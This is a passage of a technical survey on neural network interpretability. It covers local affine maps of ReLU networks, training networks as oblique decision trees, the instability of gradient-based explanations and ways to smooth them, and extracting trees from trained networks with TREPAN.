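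Different linear maps can also agree with a network at the same point. For example, the product ab equals 6 at a = 2 and b = 3. Holding a fixed gives the map 2b, and holding b fixed gives 3a. Both maps are exact at that point, but using 2b attributes the whole output to b, while using 3a attributes it to a. Golden has to make this choice for Llama 3, whose MLPs multiply two input-dependent factors, and holds one factor fixed. Holding the attention weights fixed similarly leaves out how the text determined them.

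Golden acknowledges most of this. The later version uses the term "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear, and in both versions Golden warns that the matrices change sharply a short distance from the input. Golden adds that whether a map holds near its input matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens. That is reasonable for points that correspond to no text, but changing one word still requires new matrices. The maps come with no region or inequality that defines when each can be reused, so a collection of them does not form a tree.

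The matrices may still be informative about individual predictions. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". Golden also found that each matrix acts mainly along a few directions. This is weaker evidence of simplicity than it seems, because a matrix that acts along a single direction can reproduce any one output exactly. Golden also took a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" and applied it inside models as they continued other texts. All three published continuations then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, but three selected examples are only preliminary evidence.

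### Rules for attention

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, object that earlier work on transformer circuits treats the attention pattern as a constant and so leaves it unexplained. They describe the vectors inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, as combinations of *features*, which are directions learned by a separate network. They then look for rules that hold across texts and predict when a feature in an attention head's output becomes active.

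A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If". An absence rule suppresses a feature. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English" unless the city is Montreal. The result of a counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often. All three follow from the attention formula, because a token can attract attention and then either raise or lower the feature.

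Friedman and colleagues report that a majority of features can be described well by about 100 skip-gram rules each. In higher layers, features needed more rules and the rules were less accurate. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 random texts that did not activate it, leaving out weak activations. The rules approximate the features rather than rewriting them exactly.

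## Can a ReLU network be trained as a decision tree?

A ReLU network can be trained as a decision tree. The designer chooses the tree's depth in advance, trains a ReLU network equivalent to a tree of that depth, and reads the tree off the trained weights. This lets the designer train an oblique tree by gradient descent, the standard method for networks, which repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

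Gradient descent does not work on an ordinary decision tree, because a slight change to one of its tests usually leaves every training example in the same leaf, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. Many tree algorithms instead choose one test at a time, starting from the root. This is easy for axis-aligned splits, because 100 examples with ten features allow at most about 1,000 different splits, but oblique splits can divide the same examples in more than 10^13 ways.

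### Locally constant networks

Lee and Jaakkola call their solution a *locally constant network*. The activation pattern and A, the gradient of the output with respect to the input, are both constant within an activation region. Any function of either is therefore also constant within each region and can jump at the boundaries, like the output of a tree with constant leaves.

In its simplest form, a locally constant network consists of a ReLU network and a table that assigns an output value to each activation pattern. Every unit receives the original input as well as the outputs of all earlier layers. Lee and Jaakkola illustrate this with two units in separate layers, whose pre-activations one can write as

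z1 = x1 − x2 + 1 and z2 = −4x1 + x2 + 4 + 4 ReLU(z1).

If z1 is negative, the last term disappears and z2 = −4x1 + x2 + 4. If z1 is positive, the last term adds 4(x1 − x2 + 1), which gives z2 = −3x2 + 8. The second test therefore depends on the answer to the first:

```
x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0?
  yes: −3x2 + 8 ≥ 0?
    yes: value for (on, on)
    no:  value for (on, off)
  no:  −4x1 + x2 + 4 ≥ 0?
    yes: value for (off, on)
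    no:  value for (off, off)
```

At the input (0, 2), z1 is −1, so the second test uses −4x1 + x2 + 4, which equals 6. The input reaches the leaf for (off, on), and the output is the table entry for that pattern. All four patterns are feasible, and each can have any value in the table.

### The equivalence proof

Lee and Jaakkola prove that locally constant networks and oblique trees with constant leaves can represent exactly the same functions. A network with M layers of one unit each becomes a tree of depth M in the same way as a trained network does. If a layer has several units, one can first put each unit in its own layer and set the weights between them to zero.

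In the opposite direction, a tree of depth T has up to 2^T − 1 tests, and a single hidden layer can hold one unit for each. These units do not feed into one another, so each can have any weights. The table gives each pattern the value of the leaf that its answers lead to, ignoring tests that are not on the path. A tree of depth 3 needs seven units, and the table maps their 128 conceivable patterns to eight leaf values.

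The two constructions are not equally compact. Converting the seven-unit network back into a tree would give seven levels instead of three, at least until one removed the unnecessary tests.

Researchers had built networks from trees long before this. In *entropy nets*, which Sethi proposed in 1990, the first layer has one unit for each test in a finished tree. The next layer has one unit per leaf, which takes the AND of the test results on its path, and the last layer combines the leaves of each class with OR. Brent (1991), who also derived networks from trees, wrote that the idea was "by no means new". Effective methods for learning trees already existed, but networks were still difficult to train, so researchers used the tree to give the network a good starting point, the reverse of Lee and Jaakkola's aim.

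### How a few units stand for many leaves

M ReLU units can represent a tree with up to 2^M leaves and 2^M − 1 tests. With 2,048 input features, 12 units need about 25,000 weights and biases. A tree of depth 12 in which every test has its own weights and bias needs about 8.4 million.

The saving comes from a restriction on the tests. In the two-unit example, the two second-level expressions differ by 4(x1 − x2 + 1), which is a multiple of the root's expression. This difference is zero on the root's boundary, so the boundaries of the two second-level tests must meet there, at the point (5/3, 8/3). A tree with the same root could instead test x1 > 0 on one branch and x2 > 0 on the other. These boundaries reach the root's line at different points, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so two units can't represent the tree if its four leaves have different values, but three units in a single layer can.

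Lee and Jaakkola prove the general rule that if two branches differ in only one earlier answer, the weights of their next tests differ by a multiple of the weights of the test where the branches separated. They present this weight sharing as an advantage, because a model with fewer free parameters is less likely to overfit, or fit accidental details of the training data. Weight sharing also lets training adjust tests on branches that no training example reaches.

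### Training through the gradients

The table is convenient for the proof but unsuitable for gradient descent because the gradient of the error is zero almost everywhere, as with an ordinary tree. Lee and Jaakkola replace the pattern with the gradients of all hidden units' outputs with respect to the input, and the table with a second model that predicts from these gradients. In the two-unit example, when only the second unit is on, its gradient is (−4, 1). Changing the weight −4 changes this gradient and therefore the prediction, even if the pattern stays the same.

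Using the gradient of the final output alone would lose information. In the example network from the first section, y is −2 in one region and −1 in another, and its gradient is (0, 0) in both. The hidden units' gradients distinguish the regions, because h2's gradient is (1, 1) in the first and (0, 0) in the second. Lee and Jaakkola prove that the hidden units' gradients always identify the activation pattern. If a unit is on with a zero gradient, its pre-activation is constant as long as the earlier units keep the same states, so it can't be off under those states.

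One problem remains: a unit that is off has a zero gradient whatever its weights are, so training can't improve it. During training, Lee and Jaakkola mix ReLU with *softplus*, the smooth function log(1 + e^z):

a = λ ReLU(z) + (1 − λ) log(1 + e^z).

They raise λ gradually from near 0 to 1 during training, a procedure called annealing. The slope of softplus at z = −1 is about 0.27, so a unit that would be off under ReLU still receives a gradient. At λ = 1 only ReLU remains, so the result is an exact tree.

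The method needs the gradient of every unit, which would normally take a separate backward pass per unit. Lee and Jaakkola compute all the gradients in one forward pass by reusing those of earlier units. If both units in the example are on, the gradient of the first is (1, −1), and that of the second is (−4, 1) + 4(1, −1) = (0, −3). The number of steps grows as M² instead of M³.

They also use DropConnect, which sets randomly chosen weights to zero during training. Because the branches share weights, removing one weight changes many tests at once and can turn on units that were stuck off.

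For classification, the second model is linear, so the leaves' scores also cannot be set independently. The gradient of the i-th unit is always a combination of the weight vectors of the first i units. Once the tests are fixed, the scores of all 4,096 leaves of a 12-unit network therefore depend on at most 1 + 12 · 13/2 = 79 adjustable numbers, whereas a table with a separate score for each leaf would have 4,096. For regression, Lee and Jaakkola also tried more flexible models with up to four hidden layers.

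### Results on molecules

Lee and Jaakkola tested the method on five data sets from MoleculeNet, a collection of benchmarks for predicting molecular properties. Four are classification sets, whose inputs were 2,048 yes/no features that record which chemical substructures a molecule contains. These sets range from 1,427 molecules (SIDER, on side effects) to 41,127 (HIV, on inhibiting the virus). The fifth set, PDBbind, has 11,908 examples and is used to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins.

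The baselines included three methods that train a single tree. CART grows an axis-aligned tree from the root down, and HHCART does the same with oblique splits. TAO repeatedly retrains the tests at one depth of an existing tree while keeping its other tests fixed. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many trees. The table gives AUC for the classification sets, where higher is better, and root-mean-square error for PDBbind, where lower is better.

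| Method | Bace | HIV | SIDER | Tox21 | PDBbind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.651 | 1.573 |
| HHCART | 0.545 | 0.636 | 0.570 | 0.638 | 1.530 |
| TAO | 0.734 | 0.627 | 0.577 | 0.676 | not applicable |
| Locally constant network | 0.839 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.781 | 1.508 |
| The same with softplus throughout | 0.854 | 0.738 | 0.653 | 0.814 | 1.369 |
| Ensemble of softplus networks | 0.874 | 0.757 | 0.685 | 0.822 | 1.219 |
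| Random forest | 0.869 | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.839 | 1.256 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.859 | 0.748 | 0.668 | 0.812 | 1.247 |

The locally constant network was the best single tree on every data set, by a wide margin in classification and narrowly on PDBbind. The versions that did even better are not trees. A network that keeps softplus has no sharp regions, and the ensemble sums many such networks, training each new one while the earlier ones stay fixed. The ensemble beat gradient boosting on every data set but lost to random forests on HIV and Tox21.

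On the HIV data, training needed annealing to succeed, and DropConnect improved the results further. TAO fitted the training data about as well as the locally constant network but did worse on new molecules, which supports the claim that weight sharing limits overfitting.

Most of the possible leaves remained empty. In a network with 12 units trained on the Bace data, only 86 of 4,096 patterns occurred in the training set. About 8% of the test molecules had patterns absent from the training set, and the network ranked them no worse than the others (0.89 against 0.84). At depth 11 it ranked them worse (0.77 against 0.84), so the evidence that sharing trains empty leaves well is mixed.

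These trees are not easy to read because each test can involve all 2,048 features. Lee and Jaakkola's picture of a 16-leaf tree, which they describe as a proof of concept, shows only the largest weights in each test.

### Whether the method still leads

In *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*, Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021) reran locally constant networks on a wider range of data. Their method, Dense Gradient Trees (DGT), gives every test its own weights. It predicts with hard yes/no answers but replaces the hard step with a sloping line to compute gradients, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. Training therefore uses the gradient of a function that differs slightly from the tree that makes the predictions.

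*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) removes this mismatch with an architecture called DTSemNet. It has one trainable linear unit per test, whose output v feeds both ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Unless v is zero, one of these is positive and the other is zero. A leaf's score is the sum of all these terms except those that are positive only when the input violates a condition on the leaf's path. The omitted terms are all zero for the leaf that the tree would choose, but include at least one positive term for every other leaf, so the tree's choice has the highest score.

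Take the tree that two locally constant units could not represent, with x1 − x2 + 1 > 0 at the root, x1 > 0 on the "yes" branch and x2 > 0 on the "no" branch. At the input (2, 1), the three expressions equal 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5:

| Leaf | Terms it loses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| root yes, x1 > 0 | none | 5 |
| root yes, x1 ≤ 0 | 2 from the x1 test | 3 |
| root no, x2 > 0 | 2 from the root | 3 |
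| root no, x2 ≤ 0 | 2 from the root, 1 from the x2 test | 2 |

The last row shows an error in the published proof, which subtracts only one term from each wrong leaf's score. Losing more terms lowers the score further, so the theorem still holds. For classification, ordinary gradient descent on these scores trains the tree directly, without annealing. For regression, Panda and colleagues put a linear model in each leaf. They begin by averaging the predictions of the four highest-scoring leaves and gradually reduce the number to one.

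The next table combines results from both papers. The first four rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give AUC.

| Data | CART | Locally constant network | DGT | TAO | DTSemNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 70.1 | 66.3 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| MNIST | 85.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Pendigits | 89.9 | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| Protein | 57.5 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
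| Bace | 0.697 | 0.791 | 0.767 | 0.734 | not tested |
| HIV | 0.562 | 0.738 | 0.712 | 0.627 | not tested |

Panda and colleagues did not test locally constant networks, so the comparison with DTSemNet is indirect. However, they used the same eight larger classification sets as Karthikeyan and colleagues, and DTSemNet scored higher on all eight. Locally constant networks are therefore no longer the best choice for general tabular data. Locally constant networks still beat DGT and TAO on the two molecular sets, where nobody has reported results for DTSemNet. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) surveys gradient-trained trees and lists DTSemNet for hard oblique trees, which send each input down exactly one branch.

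Karthikeyan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the restricted class of trees. This is plausible for Letter, a task with 26 classes and only 16 features. At depth 10, a locally constant network defines all its tests with 215 parameters, while an unrestricted tree uses 17,391. On the molecular data, with thousands of features and sometimes few examples, the restriction could help by preventing overfitting. Neither paper isolates the effect of parameter sharing by varying it alone.

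PDBbind is a poor test of any of these methods because splitting the data gains almost nothing over a single linear model. In the rerun, linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients had an error of 1.35, while locally constant networks and DGT both had an error of 1.39. DTSemNet, with a linear model in each of its four leaves, reached 1.34.

All the oblique methods produce tests that can involve every feature. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* instead uses gradient descent to train trees with hard axis-aligned splits.

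### From control policies to programs

A tree with linear tests and linear leaves is also a short program of nested if-then-else statements. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* uses this fact to produce readable control programs through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates future rewards. Only the actor has to become a program, so the researchers keep it very small and give the critic two layers of 256 units.

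The method, called RES, trains the actor as an ordinary ReLU network and then converts it exactly. The researchers rejected locally constant networks because it was unclear how to schedule the annealing when training data arrive continuously.

Their clearest example is a version of the MountainCar task, in which the car has to build up momentum to climb the hill. The actor had a single hidden unit, so the program had one test and two formulas. The velocity terms dominated the test and one of the formulas, and the researchers simplified the program by hand: if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise, accelerate right. This version is easy to remember but only approximates the exact program. It earned an average reward of 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the exact program, and 90 counts as solving the task.

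On eight harder control tasks, RES with trees of depth six was compared with π-PRL, a method that trains soft trees, which blend the outputs of several branches. According to the paper's text, RES had the higher average reward on six tasks, but the results table shows only five. Actors with 32 units did better on most tasks. The average reward rose from 7,741 to 11,428 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but fell from 366 to 271 on a swimming task.

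The researchers shortened the larger programs by deleting every branch that the actor had not used in the simulator. They report that this reduced the depth from 32 to between 8 and 12, but they calculated these depths as the base-2 logarithm of the number of remaining patterns, so the programs still had roughly 200 to 5,000 branches. The shortened programs match the network only in situations like those the simulator produced.

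One can also learn such programs without first training an ordinary network. In *Programming by Rewards*, Natarajan, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2020) found that many handwritten rules already consist of linear expressions and nested if-then-else statements. They used gradient-based methods to learn nearly 70 ranking rules for PROSE, a system that writes programs from examples. After about 250 evaluations, the learned rules were roughly as accurate as rules that experts had tuned over several years.

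Panda and colleagues trained control policies directly as DTSemNet trees. On a simulated lunar landing with four possible actions, a tree of depth five earned an average reward of 252.5, compared with 245 for a neural network with a similar number of weights and 183.6 for DGT. These results show that small oblique trees can control simple systems well, but they do not measure whether people understand the trees. The RES researchers acknowledge that they, like earlier researchers, assumed that oblique trees are interpretable.

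## Do neighbouring regions give similar explanations?

Neighbouring regions can give very different explanations. In the example network, moving from (2, 0.49) to (2, 0.51) lowers the output only from 1.00 to 0.98, but changes the coefficients from (2, 0) to (2, −2). Judging by the coefficients, x2 is irrelevant at (2, 0.49) and as influential as x1 at (2, 0.51). Both local affine maps are exact, and the network classifies both points as positive.

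### Why the coefficients jump

A ReLU is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Suppose an input crosses the boundary of one unit with pre-activation z while all other units keep their states. The unit contributes nothing when off and adds s · z to the network's output when on, where s is the combined weight of the active paths from the unit to the output. Since z is zero at the boundary, the output doesn't jump. But the coefficients change at once by s times the gradient of z, which doesn't shrink near the boundary.

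The boundary between (2, 0.49) and (2, 0.51) is where u2 = 0. Near this boundary, u2 equals 2x2 − 1, so its gradient is (0, 2). The output subtracts ReLU(u2), so s = −1 and the coefficients change by (0, −2).

The jump does not shrink as the two inputs move closer together. Between (2, 0.499) and (2, 0.501), the output changes by only 0.002, but the coefficient of x2 still changes by 2. A fixed network has finitely many local affine maps, so there is a limit to how much its coefficients can change. The ratio of that change to the change in input has no limit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that a tiny change of input can alter the gradient-based explanation of a ReLU network by an arbitrarily large amount, but for the coefficients of a fixed network this is true only of the ratio.

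### The distance to the nearest boundary

How far can an input move before its coefficients might change? Inside a region, each unit's pre-activation z is affine, so the distance from the input to the line or hyperplane where z = 0 is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove that the smallest of these distances is the distance to the edge of the region. At (3, 1) the calculation is:

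| Unit | Pre-activation | Gradient | Length of gradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 2 | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| z2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| u1 | 3 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| u2 | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.5 |

The nearest boundary is 0.5 away, at x2 = 0.5. From (2, 0.51), it is 0.01 away. A unit whose gradient is zero has no boundary nearby, so it is not included in the comparison.

The distance to the nearest boundary is a guaranteed minimum for how far the coefficients stay the same, because the formula may not change at that boundary. At (1, −0.5), the nearest boundary is x1 − x2 = 1, about 0.35 away, but the formula is x1 − x2 − 1 on both sides. The coefficients stay the same up to a distance of 1.06.

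An image can cross a boundary that looks fairly distant without any pixel changing visibly, because small changes to many pixels add up. If a unit gives equal weight to 784 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the image by 0.01 · √784 = 0.28 towards the unit's boundary.

### Evidence from trained networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured instability with a *local Lipschitz estimate*, the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input that they found within a neighbourhood of the input. For the coefficients of a ReLU network, this ratio is zero if the neighbourhood contains no boundary. If it contains a boundary at distance r from the input, the ratio is at least the size of the jump in the coefficients divided by r. At (2, 0.49), this lower bound is 2/0.01 = 200.

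One study compared seven explanation methods on 100 test images of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network. Small changes to the images altered the explanations from all seven methods, and LIME's changed most. In one example with natural photographs, the network gave the original image a probability of 0.7308 for its class and the altered image 0.7307, but the gradient maps for the two images looked very different. Overall, methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than methods that use gradients.

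Region boundaries cannot explain all of these results. The tests on tabular data used random forests and, for a data set on criminal defendants, logistic regression, which applies the same coefficients to everyone. LIME and SHAP, which also queries the model, still gave noticeably different explanations for similar people.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that altered its explanation but not its predicted class. They used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and an existing network, SqueezeNet. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a truck,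 these changes moved the focus of the explanation to a cloud above it.

Such a change is awkward to design for a ReLU network because the coefficients are constant within a region, so their derivative is zero there and doesn't show which way to move the input. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus to find the changes, then confirmed that they worked on the original network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used the same substitution in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* to reproduce an explanation of their choice, such as giving a photograph of a dog the explanation for a photograph of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

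#### Depth and random weights

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed that the gradients at different inputs become less alike as a network gets deeper. Their proof concerns networks with random initial weights and pairs of inputs for which half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Over L layers, a share of (1/2)^L of all paths is active for one input and (1/4)^L for both. The weights of different paths are uncorrelated, so only shared paths make the gradients similar. The correlation is therefore

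(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1/2^L.

Without skip connections, the correlation is about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections raise it to (3/4)^L for L layers, or about 0.06 for ten. With batch normalisation and smaller weights on the nonlinear branches, the correlation falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for such a network with 100 layers.

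These results don't directly describe trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which the number of regions near the data dropped late in training. The condition on pairs of inputs also excludes very close neighbours, which usually share most of their activation pattern.

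### Training for wider regions

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the distance formula to train networks with wider regions. For each hidden unit, they add a penalty to the training error:

‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|).

The first term shortens the gradient of the pre-activation z, and the second pushes z at least 1 away from zero. Both increase |z|/‖∇z‖. The penalty doesn't use labels, and C sets the balance between the two terms.

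On MNIST, they compared an ordinary network with two networks trained this way. One had to match the ordinary network's accuracy on a validation set, and the other could lose one percentage point:

| Training | Test accuracy | Median distance to a boundary | Different regions among 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Wider regions, same accuracy | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
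| Wider regions, lower accuracy | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median distance grew about 15-fold at the same accuracy and about 50-fold at the lower accuracy, but it was still tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. The ordinary network's median distance is much shorter than that, and 0.0092 is just over two grey levels in a single pixel. Almost every test image still had its own region, whereas in the much smaller OpenBox networks, about half the images had the same coefficients as their nearest neighbour.

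Computing the gradient of every hidden unit takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues fix the activation pattern, feed in an input of all zeros and then one input per feature with a single 1, and subtract the first result from each of the others. With the pattern fixed as it is at (3, 1), where all units are on, (0, 0) gives u2 = −1 and (0, 1) gives u2 = 1, so the coefficient of x2 in u2 is 2. Even so, a full training step took about 20 times as long as usual. Using only a few randomly chosen pixels at each step reduced this to just over twice as long, with comparable results.

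The benefit was much smaller than on MNIST for a larger network, which had 18 layers and skip connections and was tested on colour photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. The distances required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured the average change in the gradient near each test image. The median fell from 777 to 732, or about 6%, with no loss of accuracy.

An option that needs less computation is to train with a higher learning rate, which makes each weight update larger. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that this made gradient explanations harder to disrupt with almost no extra computation. Adding an explicit penalty on curvature gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long. Their theorem assumes a loss with continuous second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at its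 region boundaries, so only the experiments support the finding for ReLU networks. The gain often did not extend to explanations based on attention weights.

All these methods produce a different network. If the new network still uses ReLU, its local affine maps describe it exactly, but they aren't guaranteed to describe a network that is already in use.

### Smoothing the explanation

One can also leave the network alone and compute the explanation differently. The table shows how three such methods change the coefficient of x2 in the example network:

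| Method | At (2, 0.49) | At (2, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact local affine map | 0 | −2 |
| Copy of the network with softplus, β = 10 | −0.91 | −1.11 |
| Average over random nearby inputs, standard deviation 0.1 | −0.92 | −1.08 |
| Average along the line from (0, 0) | −0.80 | −0.84 |

#### Softplus copies

Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with log(1 + e^(βz))/β when they compute the explanation. A smaller β makes this function bend more gradually. They prove that the explanation's maximum rate of change along a surface of constant output is proportional to β. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, and values of β around 1 worked well in their tests.

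The coefficients describe the softplus copy, not the ReLU network. At (2, 0.49) the copy outputs 0.94, while the ReLU network outputs 1.00. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such differences can accumulate with depth. With β = 1, applying softplus to 0 once gives log 2, or about 0.69, and applying it ten times in a row gives log 11, or about 2.4. The paper proposes a corrected version of softplus as a remedy.

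Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025) call the difference between explanations of the original and smoothed models the "explanation gap". They argue that the grainy look of ReLU gradients reflects sharp changes in the network's function rather than noise, so they smooth the activation function before training. Across three image datasets, smoother activation functions gave smoother gradients on average. These gradients come from the network that makes the predictions, but a network with smooth activation functions can't be rewritten exactly as a finite tree.

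#### Averages over inputs

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added. At (2, 0.49), about 46% of the noisy copies land above x2 = 0.5, where the coefficient is −2, so the average is about −0.92. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a limit on how fast this average can change, which depends on the size of the gradients and the amount of noise but not on the number of features. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the method usually takes 10 to 50 runs of the network.

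Unlike a softplus copy, SmoothGrad uses the original network's coefficients. With enough samples, it accurately estimates their average over a neighbourhood, but no region has a coefficient of −0.92.

Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 0.49), it assigns 2.39 to x1 and −0.39 to x2, which add up to 2, the increase in the output from −1 to 1. At (2, 0.51) the values are 2.41 and −0.43, so the explanation barely changes. Ghorbani and colleagues found this method the hardest to attack of the three they tried. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a more stable version and reports gains as large on ReLU-based networks as on smooth ones.

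The result depends on the baseline, and the output may be flat along the whole line. Between (0, 0) and (0, 1), the example network always returns −1, so both features receive zero attribution. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a similar example to show that neither ordinary nor integrated gradients can establish that a feature is unimportant.

#### Merged regions

Merging regions with similar formulas also removes jumps in slope between them, but it introduces an error. The jumps are part of the function, so any method that describes its slopes exactly, such as merging only regions with identical formulas, has to keep every jump.

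### A fault of the explanation or a fact about the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute unstable explanations to the network. They point out that a gradient correctly measures how sensitive the output is to small changes at a given input, both before and after an attack. This argument is hard to dispute for exact local affine maps, since the example network's output does stop responding to x2 below x2 = 0.5. The argument also fits the evidence that changing how a network is trained can stabilise its explanations without changing the explanation method. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks whose predictions are harder to disrupt have gradient maps that are easier to interpret.

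The argument is weaker for LIME and SHAP. They gave unstable explanations even for logistic regression, so at least part of the instability comes from the methods themselves.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether a correct but unstable explanation is useful depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network may want to see every quirk, including its reliance on background noise. But to learn about the phenomenon the network is modelling, a user needs to know which features matter consistently across similar inputs.

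The size of the region matters for the same reason. If the nearest boundary is 0.0006 away, the coefficients are guaranteed to hold only for changes too small to see, so we can't use them to tell what would happen if part of the image were darker. Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing a manipulated image's explanation restored the original explanation. This suggests that the manipulation had changed the gradient at a fine scale but left the network's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood mostly intact.

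The example network shows the same difference between scales. Near (2, 0.49), the coefficients (2, 0) describe the score correctly, but they can mislead a reader into thinking that x2 doesn't affect the class, which would change if x2 rose to 1. Reporting the distance to the nearest boundary with the coefficients would at least show the reader that they hold only until x2 rises by 0.01.

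## Can a small tree imitate the network?

A small tree can often reproduce most of a network's decisions, but rarely all of them. The error depends on how well the tests in the tree suit the network's decision boundary. In the example network, this boundary is the slanted line x1 − x2 = 1, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase. If inputs fall evenly over the square where both features run from 0 to 3, the best staircases of each size have this fidelity:

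| Tests | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 77.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 5 | 95.6% |
| 10 | 11 | 98.0% |
| 22 | 23 | 99.0% |

The tree with two tests predicts the positive class when x1 > 1.67 and x2 < 1.33. It is right on most inputs, but it does not show that the class depends only on the difference between the features.

One way to get a small tree is to fit it to a finished network, but the tree then only approximates that network. Another is to train the network so that a small tree fits it well, but the result is a different network from the one ordinary training would have produced.

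### Growing a tree from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. TREPAN needs only the network's predicted class for each input, so it works with any architecture.

Ordinary tree algorithms such as C4.5 run short of data near the bottom of a tree, because every split divides the training examples into smaller groups. TREPAN generates additional inputs to make up for this. It estimates how each feature is distributed in the training data, then draws a value for each feature separately, ensuring that the resulting input passes all the tests on the path to the current node. The network then labels the input. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs before each split, including both training examples and generated inputs.

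The algorithm always expands the node where a split could improve fidelity most. It scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. Growth stops at a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments, or when nearly all inputs at every remaining node belong to one class.

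TREPAN also allows *M-of-N tests*, which hold when at least M of N conditions are true. For three yes/no features a, b and c, the test 2-of-{a, not b, c} requires at least two of the three conditions. An ordinary tree needs five tests for this. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the M-of-N test is the same as the oblique split a − b + c ≥ 1, so M-of-N tests give a tree some of the power of oblique splits while staying easier to read. To find an M-of-N test, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds more as long as they improve the split.

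Craven and Shavlik tested the method on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. C4.5, for comparison, learned from the true labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
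| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The heart-disease result is clear evidence that querying helped. The C4.5 tree was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, so the two could agree on at most 86.5% of patients, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On the promoter data, however, the TREPAN tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was meant to describe. Counting tests also understates the size of TREPAN's trees, because one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. Its promoter trees had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), although its protein-coding trees still had far fewer (36 against 155).

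### Soft decision trees

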